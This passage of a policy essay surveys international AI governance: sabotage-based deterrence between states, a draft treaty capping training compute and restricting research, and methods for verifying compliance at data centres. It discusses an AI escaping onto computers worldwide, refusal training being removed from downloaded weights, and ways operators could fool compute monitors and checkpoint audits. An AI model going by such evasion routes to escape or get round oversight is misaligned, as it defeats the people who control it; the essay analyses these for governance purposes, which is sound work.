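3. Open cyberattacks on data centres.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or their power supply.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes some worse possibilities, including assassinating leading researchers and, at the most extreme, setting off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the United States. The less extreme steps are much more targeted. For example, malicious code that spoils one training run may leave the building, its staff and its other customers unharmed.

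The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the situation in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for why this tends to prevent a first strike. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and I the up-front cost. A strike is worthwhile only if the prize for success exceeds

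V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With invented values of 100 for D and 1 for I, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worthwhile if the prize is above about 12. If the chance is 10 per cent, the prize has to be above 910. Submarines and mobile missiles keep the chance of success, π, low, so attacking is hardly ever worthwhile.

A race to AGI has no such safeguard. Waiting does not make a side safer, because the loser may be unable to retaliate if the winner controls its AGI, and both sides may die if the winner loses control.

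In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that under MAIM, a state would attack before its rival finished its AI project, as the United States and Israel did with Iran's nuclear programme. Because the threat doesn't depend on retaliation, sabotage could deter even if nobody knew who had done it. The aim is to give states some years to build something more stable.

The comparison with Iran is less encouraging than it sounds, because the 2025 strikes gained only months.

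According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a stable standoff requires each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja also propose that states discuss which activities they would attack, avoid shielding their data centres in threatening ways, and gradually introduce verification. They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next.

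Delaney estimates how likely all this is to work, using the case where the United States leads and China does the sabotaging:

- There is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China would attack and delay American AI by at least six months.
- If both are true, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war.

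Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The inputs are personal judgements, and the result is very sensitive to them. With 80 per cent for each step, the result would be 51 per cent, and with 50 per cent it would be 12.5 per cent.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

A state can respond only to a project it knows about. Jason Ross Arnold makes this point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* and warns that sudden jumps in AI ability could take governments by surprise. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are computing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem, and that MAIM at least gives both sides a reason to accept verification.

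That is partly right, but Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests a difficulty. An inspector who finds a country's most important training run also identifies the best target for an attack, and under MAIM the host knows that the inspector's government is considering one.

Another criticism is that nobody can say exactly when an attack would be justified. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025), point out that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. In his later article, Delaney says that a developer could add chips and enlarge its training runs in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

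Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has yet taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a state that had not made its limits clear could still do so with a small act of sabotage.

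But this approach may not suit AI research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say that the early stages of AI speeding up its own development have arguably begun, because AI coding agents already do much of the engineering. A ban on AI-assisted research would come too late. A ban on fully autonomous research would be easier to define, but outsiders would struggle to tell when human researchers no longer made a meaningful contribution.

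David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that such a process could finish in days or weeks, before rivals had time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it takes months to years.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, make a simpler objection: a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. Unless sabotage does more harm than that, the state might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project takes money and time, which slows it down, and that threats could steer developers away from the riskiest methods. They make a decent case that threats can delay a project, but in doing so they concede that a determined state might not be deterred.

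Developers could also make their chips harder to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily. But developers might spread one training run over many smaller sites, so that attackers would need to find and disable many buildings at once. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that leading AI companies keep publishing better methods for distributing training this way.

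Better computer security causes a related problem. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Any attempt to stop a project would then be an act of war.

The most serious danger is escalation. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, and they think many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They say leaders might still risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very fast. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces so many of the chips and is already a likely place for a war to start.

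Hendrycks and Khoja say that much of this danger comes from the race itself. They expect that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals nor steal their models. That may be true, but making sabotage normal would also lower the barrier to the first attack, and each government would have to guess how far the other would go.

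MAIM also conflicts with what governments normally want from security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States threaten sanctions and other responses against any state that steals its AI models or attacks its AI infrastructure. Delaney's suggestions for making MAIM work are nearly the opposite. They include putting data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and forgoing the strongest cybersecurity. A government seems unlikely to deliberately leave its most valuable computers open to Chinese hackers, especially since other thieves could use the same weaknesses.

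### What an attack on a data centre achieves

War has already damaged commercial data centres. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it too. The attacks damaged buildings and interrupted power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage. Banks and payment companies in the region had outages, and Amazon advised customers to move their work elsewhere.

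The attacks hit general cloud data centres, so they are poor evidence of how long a strike would delay a large AI training run. They do show that fairly cheap weapons can disable a data centre, and that such attacks also harm people with no connection to AI.

The advice to move elsewhere also matters, because developers save copies of a model throughout training. If a missile destroyed a data centre on day 90 of a 100-day run, and the developer had a copy from day 89 in another city, the developer would need only 11 more days on similar hardware. At the end of 2025, Google alone had about 37 times as much hardware as a 100-day run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would need. That hardware is busy with other work, but it is spread over many sites, so an attacker who wanted a long delay would probably have to hit many of them.

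Once training is complete, attacking the data centre achieves little, because the developer can keep copies of the model elsewhere. Barnett writes that nobody has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Sabotage therefore has to come early, when the evidence of danger is weakest.

Stopping an AI that had already escaped onto computers around the world would require much cruder measures. Michael Vermeer studied some of these for RAND in 2025, including high-altitude nuclear explosions and a shutdown of the global internet. He concluded that such options would do great collateral damage and might not work. One reason they could fail, according to Barnett, is that some data centres are shielded against electromagnetic pulses.

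Using a high-altitude nuclear explosion or an internet shutdown to stop an AI would have enormous side effects. The explosion would kill few people directly, but its pulse can damage power grids and electronics over a very wide area. In 1962 an American test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and crippled several satellites. Modern hospitals, water systems and food supplies depend far more on electronics than Hawaii did then. Shutting down the internet would be easier to reverse, but it would stop payments and communications everywhere and hamper the people trying to deal with the AI.

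### Threats behind narrower limits

A narrower limit still needs something to discourage cheating. Barnett argues that states will keep to restrictions on AI only if they expect others to detect violations and respond, in extreme cases with military force. He thinks leaders who were worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to respond to violations by others. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect and stop violations.

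The response could be sanctions instead of an air strike. The Iran deal relied on the threat of renewed sanctions, but that threat lost its force once the United States restored them anyway. A threat works only if the other side believes that complying will keep it from being carried out, and that is hard to promise when a new government can reverse the policy.

The force needed to enforce a limit also depends on how quickly a violator could benefit from breaking it. A site small enough to escape satellites would need nearly four years to repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run, which leaves time for inspections, negotiations and sanctions. If a country could do it in 100 days, sanctions would probably work too slowly, leaving its rivals with sabotage or missiles. A low cap on the number of chips that can work together therefore reduces the need for violence. But unless the parties keep lowering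 the cap as algorithms improve, enforcement will increasingly depend on the threat of force.

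## A draft treaty that caps training and gathers chips into monitored sites

A treaty could limit training as well as the number of chips that work together. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and share Yudkowsky and Soares's fears about superintelligence. Their draft would stop progress towards superintelligence worldwide, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. They describe its numbers as best guesses.

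### What the draft would limit

The draft has three limits on training and one on hardware:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may spend more than 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing model.
- Any training run above 10²² FLOP needs approval in advance and is subject to monitoring.
- Any group of chips faster than 16 H100-equivalents must be on an international register and in a monitored site.

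The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is very low by 2026 standards. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 940 times as much. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already passed the limit, and a training run of that size cost only about a million dollars.

The weights of many of those models are public, so no treaty could stop people from using them. But the draft sets a separate, lower limit on further training to keep people from building them into much stronger models.

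A developer planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical body. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying.

Countries would have 120 days to find their larger clusters, register them and gather them into declared sites. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place or share a fast network, so three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would be over the limit. Big data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners. A university with 50 chips might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

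The hardware limit is meant to make the training limits hard to break in secret. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, half its speed with 8-bit numbers. If 16 of them sustain 40 per cent of that, their combined speed is

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

At that speed, someone with 16 unregistered chips could pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in about five years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent of peak speed, which shortens the times to about a week and two years.

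The margin is much smaller for further training. The same 16 chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in six months under the first set of assumptions and in about ten weeks under the second. The hardware limit is therefore fairly weak protection against someone secretly improving an existing model.

### What stays allowed

Under the draft treaty, people could still run existing models, including those trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could keep selling access to their chatbots, and most users would notice only that new and better models were no longer being released.

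Running the largest models would still require a monitored site. The owner of even one server with eight B200s (about 18 H100-equivalents) could use it only where inspectors could check that it was running an old model instead of training a new one.

Training below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. Hobbyists would rarely come near the hardware limit of 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. The technical body could grant exemptions, even for training above the ban's threshold, for uses such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as the treaty's monitors could track the chips to declared sites, although the United States and China could agree to cap yearly production.

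Scher and colleagues considered destroying chips or ending their production instead. That would lengthen breakout time, perhaps to a decade or more, because a cheating country would first have to rebuild a chip industry. They decided that the extra time wasn't clearly worth losing the chips' other uses. This choice makes their treaty a targeted restriction, though an extremely tight one.

### Why other proposals allow a thousand times more

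At least three other proposals for an international limit give figures. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "pause button" for AI training and mention 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes national laws and a treaty to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The physicist Anthony Aguirre gives his limits in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of a long essay from 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten put the four sets of figures side by side:

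| Proposal | Ban above | Licence, reporting or monitoring above | Maximum speed | Oversight of speed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training) | 10²² FLOP | none | 16 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
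| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

(Aguirre's speed limits apply to running a model. With 16-bit numbers, 10²⁰ FLOP/s is the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s.)

Existing rules are much looser than any of these. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and an American export rule used a threshold of 10²⁶ (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Neither rule is a ban, whereas Scher and colleagues would forbid training at a tenth of the European threshold.

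Much of the thousandfold gap comes from how much each plan relies on the cap. Aguirre set his above any model trained at the time, as a backstop against a runaway to superintelligence. He calls a compute limit a somewhat blunt tool that probably wouldn't prevent dangerous AGI unless the limit was quite low. To prevent dangerous AGI, he relies on licensing and on strict legal liability for systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous. *A Narrow Path* also has licences, along with bans on specific abilities such as self-improvement. Scher and colleagues don't think anyone, including regulators, can yet tell whether a more capable model would be safe, so their plan relies much more on the cap.

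The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls for a large margin for error because nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. The institute would therefore cap training well below the level of the leading models, even though it thought those models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. It also expected one or two years to pass before any treaty took effect, during which models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would improve. Even with this margin, the institute calls the threshold a gamble.

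A high cap is easier to enforce because only a few companies can approach it, which Aguirre counts as an advantage of his plan. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes a lower cap, even though it is harder to enforce, and concedes that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

GPT-6 Astra's training run came in just below Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so the next record run would probably exceed the cap. But the cap wouldn't have stopped any training run of known size so far, and developers have kept finding better methods. If the leading models of 2026 are already near the danger point, the cap should be much lower.

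### How fast the cap would have to fall

The computation needed for a given ability falls steadily. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of it may come from better training data. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a fixed cap *C* allows abilities that would have taken *C* × *rᵗ* at the start. To hold abilities constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to *C* / *rᵗ*.

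Published estimates of *r* run from about 3 to 60. Scher and colleagues use 3, from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of roughly 3 or 4. The high figure comes from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. One of the post's calculations gives 16, and its author forecast about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance of the true figure falling between 2 and 200.

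The table below starts from a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The time in brackets is how long 16 H100s would need to reach the new cap, on the same assumptions that gave five years for the starting cap.

| Yearly progress | Cap after 1 year | Cap after 2 years | Cap after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP (20 months) | 1.1 × 10²³ (7 months) | 3.7 × 10²² (10 weeks) |
| 10 times | 10²³ (6 months) | 10²² (18 days) | 10²¹ (2 days) |
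| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²² (30 days) | 2.8 × 10²⁰ (12 hours) | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ (12 minutes) |

The limit on unregistered chips would have to fall just as fast to keep the five-year margin. With threefold annual progress, the limit would fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three years. With sixtyfold annual progress, it would fall to about a quarter of an H100 after one year. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues think this may be impossible and would certainly be wrong.

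The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The highest one measures catch-up progress, or how little compute later developers need to match an ability that a leading model already has. Matching an ability is probably easier than reaching a new one, since later developers know it can be done and can train on the leading model's answers. Under a treaty, the catch-up rate would show how quickly today's best abilities could spread to small clusters, and a lower rate may better indicate how soon someone could surpass them.

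The data are also poor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but warned that the method was quite unreliable. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought its figures were too high. Epoch AI says changing some statistical assumptions could move certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

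Progress may not be smooth either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to two changes. The larger was the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. If that pattern continues, a cap could work for years and then lose most of its value after a single discovery.

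The same research found much smaller gains in small training runs, perhaps only 20-fold over a decade for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. A treaty that forced everyone to train small models might therefore slow the erosion somewhat. But a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundred million times larger than those runs, so the finding offers only limited reassurance about training near the cap.

Spreading training over many small sites would also weaken the cap.

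The draft lets the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree to keep the change. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts could put models through a broad set of tests and lower the threshold whenever one matched an earlier level of performance with less computation. This would keep the cap up to date, but inspectors couldn't enforce it if it fell so low that a few unregistered chips could exceed it in an afternoon.

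### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues therefore want to slow algorithmic progress. Their draft restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture those chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, remains unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance AI's general abilities.

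The limits on research are the most intrusive part of the draft. Some restricted research could continue under supervision. The rest would be illegal, and countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing it. American and Chinese officials would interview scientists who used to do such research, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but give three reasons for doing it here. Ordinary progress would force the limits lower until they covered home computers. A sudden advance could do the same with little warning; Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Researchers might also find a different approach to AI that needs far less hardware, which a limit on chips would hardly affect.

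Their argument, in terms of the proportionality test, is that no milder measure would achieve the aim. If progress is anywhere near the upper estimates, they are probably right that a cap on computation can't last without some limit on research, but that doesn't show that a research ban would work.

They offer several precedents. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. In gentler examples, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research from 1994, and biologists agreed among themselves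 in 1975 to avoid some dangerous experiments with DNA.

AI research is harder to contain than bomb design because its methods are already public, and a better way to train a medical model may also be a better way to train a general one. The number of people involved depends on whom governments include. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people. Tens of millions may know the basics. Interviewing the companies' technical staff is feasible, but a new approach to AI might come from a few people outside that group.

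AI systems can also do some of this research. In August 2025 it wasn't obvious to Scher and colleagues that existing models could speed up progress towards superintelligence very much, so their draft focuses on preventing new training. Now that AI coding agents do much of the engineering, allowing existing models to keep running could become a serious gap in the treaty, and the number of human researchers is a poor measure of how much research is being done.

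As a partial answer, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) suggest in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that companies make their models refuse to speed up AI research. That could work reasonably well for models that companies run themselves, but it wouldn't stop someone who had downloaded the weights and trained the refusal away. Checking what everybody asks their AI to do would catch more of this use, but would be far more intrusive than checking whether a chip is training a model.

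### What the United States and China would have to accept

The draft gives the two countries equal formal power. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so either could block a change to the treaty or overrule the technical body. Each would run checks with its own intelligence services and receive everything the technical body learned.

Both could keep some secrets. A military data centre might have more automatic monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors than a commercial one. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory of inspections, although Scher and colleagues worry that unequal rules could look unfair.

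Under a treaty that stopped both countries, the United States would mainly give up its lead over China, which is valuable but short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The United States would still keep most of the world's AI chips, and with them most of the capacity to run existing models.

China might find the draft treaty hard to accept because it forbids research on better AI chips and requires both countries' consent before anyone transfers the machines that make them. Since Huawei builds its chips without access to TSMC, these rules could preserve China's disadvantage. China might reasonably ask for a larger share of new chips in return. The draft leaves production limits to the Executive Council, so the two countries would still have to negotiate the most contentious numbers.

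Taiwan's chip factories are another difficulty, because China doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States, and they suggest a similar agreement for the chip factories.

Other countries would have no vote unless the Council admitted them. Their main incentive to join would be that only members could own large AI clusters or buy the equipment to make chips. India's old complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty would apply too, since two countries would decide how much AI everyone else may build.

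Leaving the draft treaty would be much harder than leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country would have to give 12 months' notice instead of three, and hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment before it left. Other countries could still use force against it, as a last resort, if it then tried to build superintelligence. These terms make a sudden exit less dangerous but make signing riskier, especially for the country with the most hardware to lose. It's hard to see who could make the United States or China obey them.

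### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues accept that under the treaty the world would lose the benefits of better AI, companies and financial markets would suffer, and much of the research and training at firms such as OpenAI would become illegal. They reply that existing models and specialised systems would remain, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is far more than governments tolerate from any other technology. This argument is strong for anyone who accepts the 10 per cent figure, but it will not persuade sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor.

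Scher and colleagues argue against the less burdensome plan of waiting until AI looks more dangerous and stopping then, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability. Once someone has trained such a model, governments must control who runs it as well as who trains the next one. Barnett and colleagues similarly argue that targeted oversight now could prevent much greater government intrusion later. This argument seems right for limits on training, but it is weaker for the research ban, which is already a large intrusion.

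Others would prefer a short pause, during which AI systems could work out how to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be both able to solve the problem and trustworthy. They would lift the restrictions only after years of successful safety research, and perhaps only after governments had also dealt with problems such as mass unemployment.

A government could abuse the power to monitor training, gather chips into a few sites and follow researchers from job to job. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose narrow legal powers, openness and shared international control. They think the alternative is worse, because a private company that built a superintelligence and kept control of it might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. Aguirre similarly says that government control over computation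 resembles nationalising it, but he prefers that to governments merging with AI companies and nationalising the most powerful AI itself.

That comparison assumes that the treaty would succeed. If it failed after a few years, governments might still have the registers, monitored sites and lists of researchers, and somebody might build superintelligence anyway. Shared control also protects the two countries from each other better than it protects people within either country from their own government. China could stop the United States from raising the cap, but it would have little reason to object if American officials harassed a scientist at home.

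Finally, Scher and colleagues wrote that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They hope leaders will come to understand the danger, and they suggest smaller steps in the meantime. The two countries could start with a joint declaration and secure lines between officials, then tell each other about their most powerful systems and largest training runs, and negotiate limits only after that.

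Arms control has often developed in this way, but the delay would weaken the cap. If the steps took two years, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of them would match one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, assuming threefold progress a year. At sixtyfold progress a year, it would match one that takes 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly four times as much as GPT-6 Astra's training run, and the cap would already be too high when it took effect.

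## Inspecting data centres and searching for undeclared chips

Countries are unlikely to accept a cap on training unless they can tell whether the others are keeping to it. Koopmanschap and Barten split this problem into three tasks, following a division that Scher and colleagues used in their draft treaty:

- keeping monitored chips within the rules
- tracking new chips, so that all of them end up in monitored sites
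- finding hidden chips that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits get lower. Inspectors with access to a chip can check it whatever the limit is. But lower limits mean they must also find smaller secret sites, which give off fewer signs and resemble a larger number of ordinary buildings.

### Tracking new chips

So few factories make AI chips that inspectors could follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to the data centre that installs it. Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production at any factory whose chips inspectors couldn't track. They think nobody can currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. Thieves could still take chips in transit, which matters more if a few chips are enough for a violation.

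Most of this depends on TSMC, but China would also have to let inspectors into the factories that supply Huawei. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each country does its part properly and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other.

If tracking worked, the search for hidden chips would cover only those that already existed when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think that on the order of a million of these might still be unaccounted for after investigators had traced as many owners as they could, enough for several training runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's.

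Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. A newer idea, from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), is to ask owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, which would be difficult for an owner who had secretly passed them on.

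### Six layers of checks

Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement. Some need far more access than others, and they appear below in order of increasing access.

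National intelligence agencies can recruit staff as informants, intercept messages and break into computers without the host country's permission. They already exist, and they have often told the IAEA about nuclear violations. But a host can make their work much harder by limiting a secret project to a few carefully vetted people. Their findings are also difficult for other countries to check.

Whistleblower programmes need the host's cooperation but expose few of its secrets, because inspectors would mainly learn whether a declaration was false. Employees would see, in confidence, some of what their employer had declared, and would regularly meet inspectors in person so that the employer couldn't easily silence them. Governments could set this up quickly, but it works only if somebody is willing to talk, which is more likely in a big project. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors,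 and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. A secret project will need fewer people as AI agents take over more of the engineering.

Inspectors would interview staff, who would have to answer their questions, and look for contradictions. Both sides would agree on a narrow list of topics, which would keep most trade secrets out. Interviews could be used now, though a small, well-prepared team may be able to lie consistently. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because they would be easy to abuse.

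The remaining layers need technical equipment. Analogue sensors measure a chip's power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals from the outside. They indicate roughly how hard the chip is working, and sometimes on what kind of task, without exposing the model or its data. Inspectors compare the readings with those the declared work should have produced. The comparison is imprecise because a chip may use from less than 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of its capacity, depending on the job and how well engineers have set it up.

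The best recent evidence for sensors comes from *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Kimpson recorded the current that one Nvidia H200 drew during permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. The method caught nearly all the hidden training, including training disguised in several ways, usually within seconds. However, an operator who secretly trained a model while inspectors made the first recording could leave the monitor unable to detect hidden training, with no sign of a fault. Kimpson tested only a single chip and a tiny model, so the result may not carry over to a building with thousands of chips.

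A network tap copies some of the data that passes between chips or servers. The copies could contain trade secrets, so a secured computer would analyse them and release only a short verdict. The most thorough taps would require engineers to redesign the hardware that links the chips. Taps further from the chips are easier to install but capture less, and inspectors cannot read encrypted traffic without the key.

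*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a less intrusive tap where the data centre connects to the outside world. The tap would record the time and a hash (a short code calculated from the data) for everything that went in or out. If inspectors later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched that traffic.

Security features inside the chips could give inspectors the most information. A chip could sign a record of the code and data it had used, and a feature called Confidential Computing could let inspectors run agreed tests on that code and data without being able to copy them. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have all built or announced versions of this feature. But individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and the inspecting country may not trust the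 company that designed the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion, at $30,000 each.

The host also worries that a sensor or tap might contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the same simple designs, scan the devices and dismantle a random sample. This would take a lot of work, because precise monitoring might need a device for every AI chip.

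No layer has to be perfect. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and failed independently, all three would miss it only one time in eight. Attempts to defeat one layer can also be caught by another. For example, a state that tampered with its chips would need engineers to do it, and one of them might report it.

Ordinary visits are the most practical starting point. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart say most of the technical methods need years of development, though they think closer physical access can often substitute for missing technology. An agreement made in a hurry would therefore probably be more intrusive than one governments had prepared for.

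### Re-running a sample of the work

Sensors can estimate how much work the chips did, but the operator might still lie about what the work was. Inspectors can check the operator's account by repeating some of the work. During training, developers save copies of the model called checkpoints. An inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, runs the declared code on the declared data starting from the earlier one, and sees whether the result matches the later one. The match need not be exact, because AI hardware produces small random differences. For a finished model, the inspector can rerun a sample of users' requests and compare the answers.

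No company would hand its code and weights to a foreign government for inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small "trusted cluster" instead. The inspectors provide and guard the computers, while the host controls what information leaves. The cluster can take in a large model and release only a result such as "pass" or "fail".

Suppose a training run has 10,000 segments between checkpoints, and the operator invented the records for 500 of them to hide time spent on forbidden training. A single random check has a 95 per cent chance of missing the fraud. With *n* checks, the chance of catching it is about

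1 − 0.95ⁿ

That gives a 64 per cent chance of catching the operator with 20 checks and a 95 per cent chance with 60, which would repeat only 0.6 per cent of the original computation. If the operator had invented only 100 segments, 60 checks would catch it just 45 per cent of the time, and inspectors would need about 300 checks to reach 95 per cent.

The calculation assumes that an invented segment fails when inspectors repeat it, but an operator might be able to design code or data that makes it pass. Researchers have proposed several defences, such as requiring a provably random order for the training data, or testing whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it supposedly saw last. An operator could also join the records of two different training runs, which might leave only one bad segment. Sixty random checks would find that segment less than 1 per cent of the time, so inspectors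 would also need a test that needs little enough computation to run on every segment. Baker and colleagues note that experiments on these defences have been limited.

Re-running also checks only work that the operator declares. To rule out secret work on the same chips, inspectors have to add up the declared chip-hours and check whether they account for nearly all the available time. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days and inspectors can't account for 5 per cent of the time, or 36,000 chip-hours. Using 8-bit numbers at 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips could do about 10²³ FLOP in that time, which is the most further training the draft treaty would allow for any one model.

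Baker and colleagues accept margins like this because they want to detect thousands of chips running for months. On the same assumptions, 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times the threshold at which the draft treaty bans new training runs. Their methods would suit a looser treaty, but the draft treaty's limits would require much tighter accounting or inspectors who were nearly always present.

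### What satellites can find

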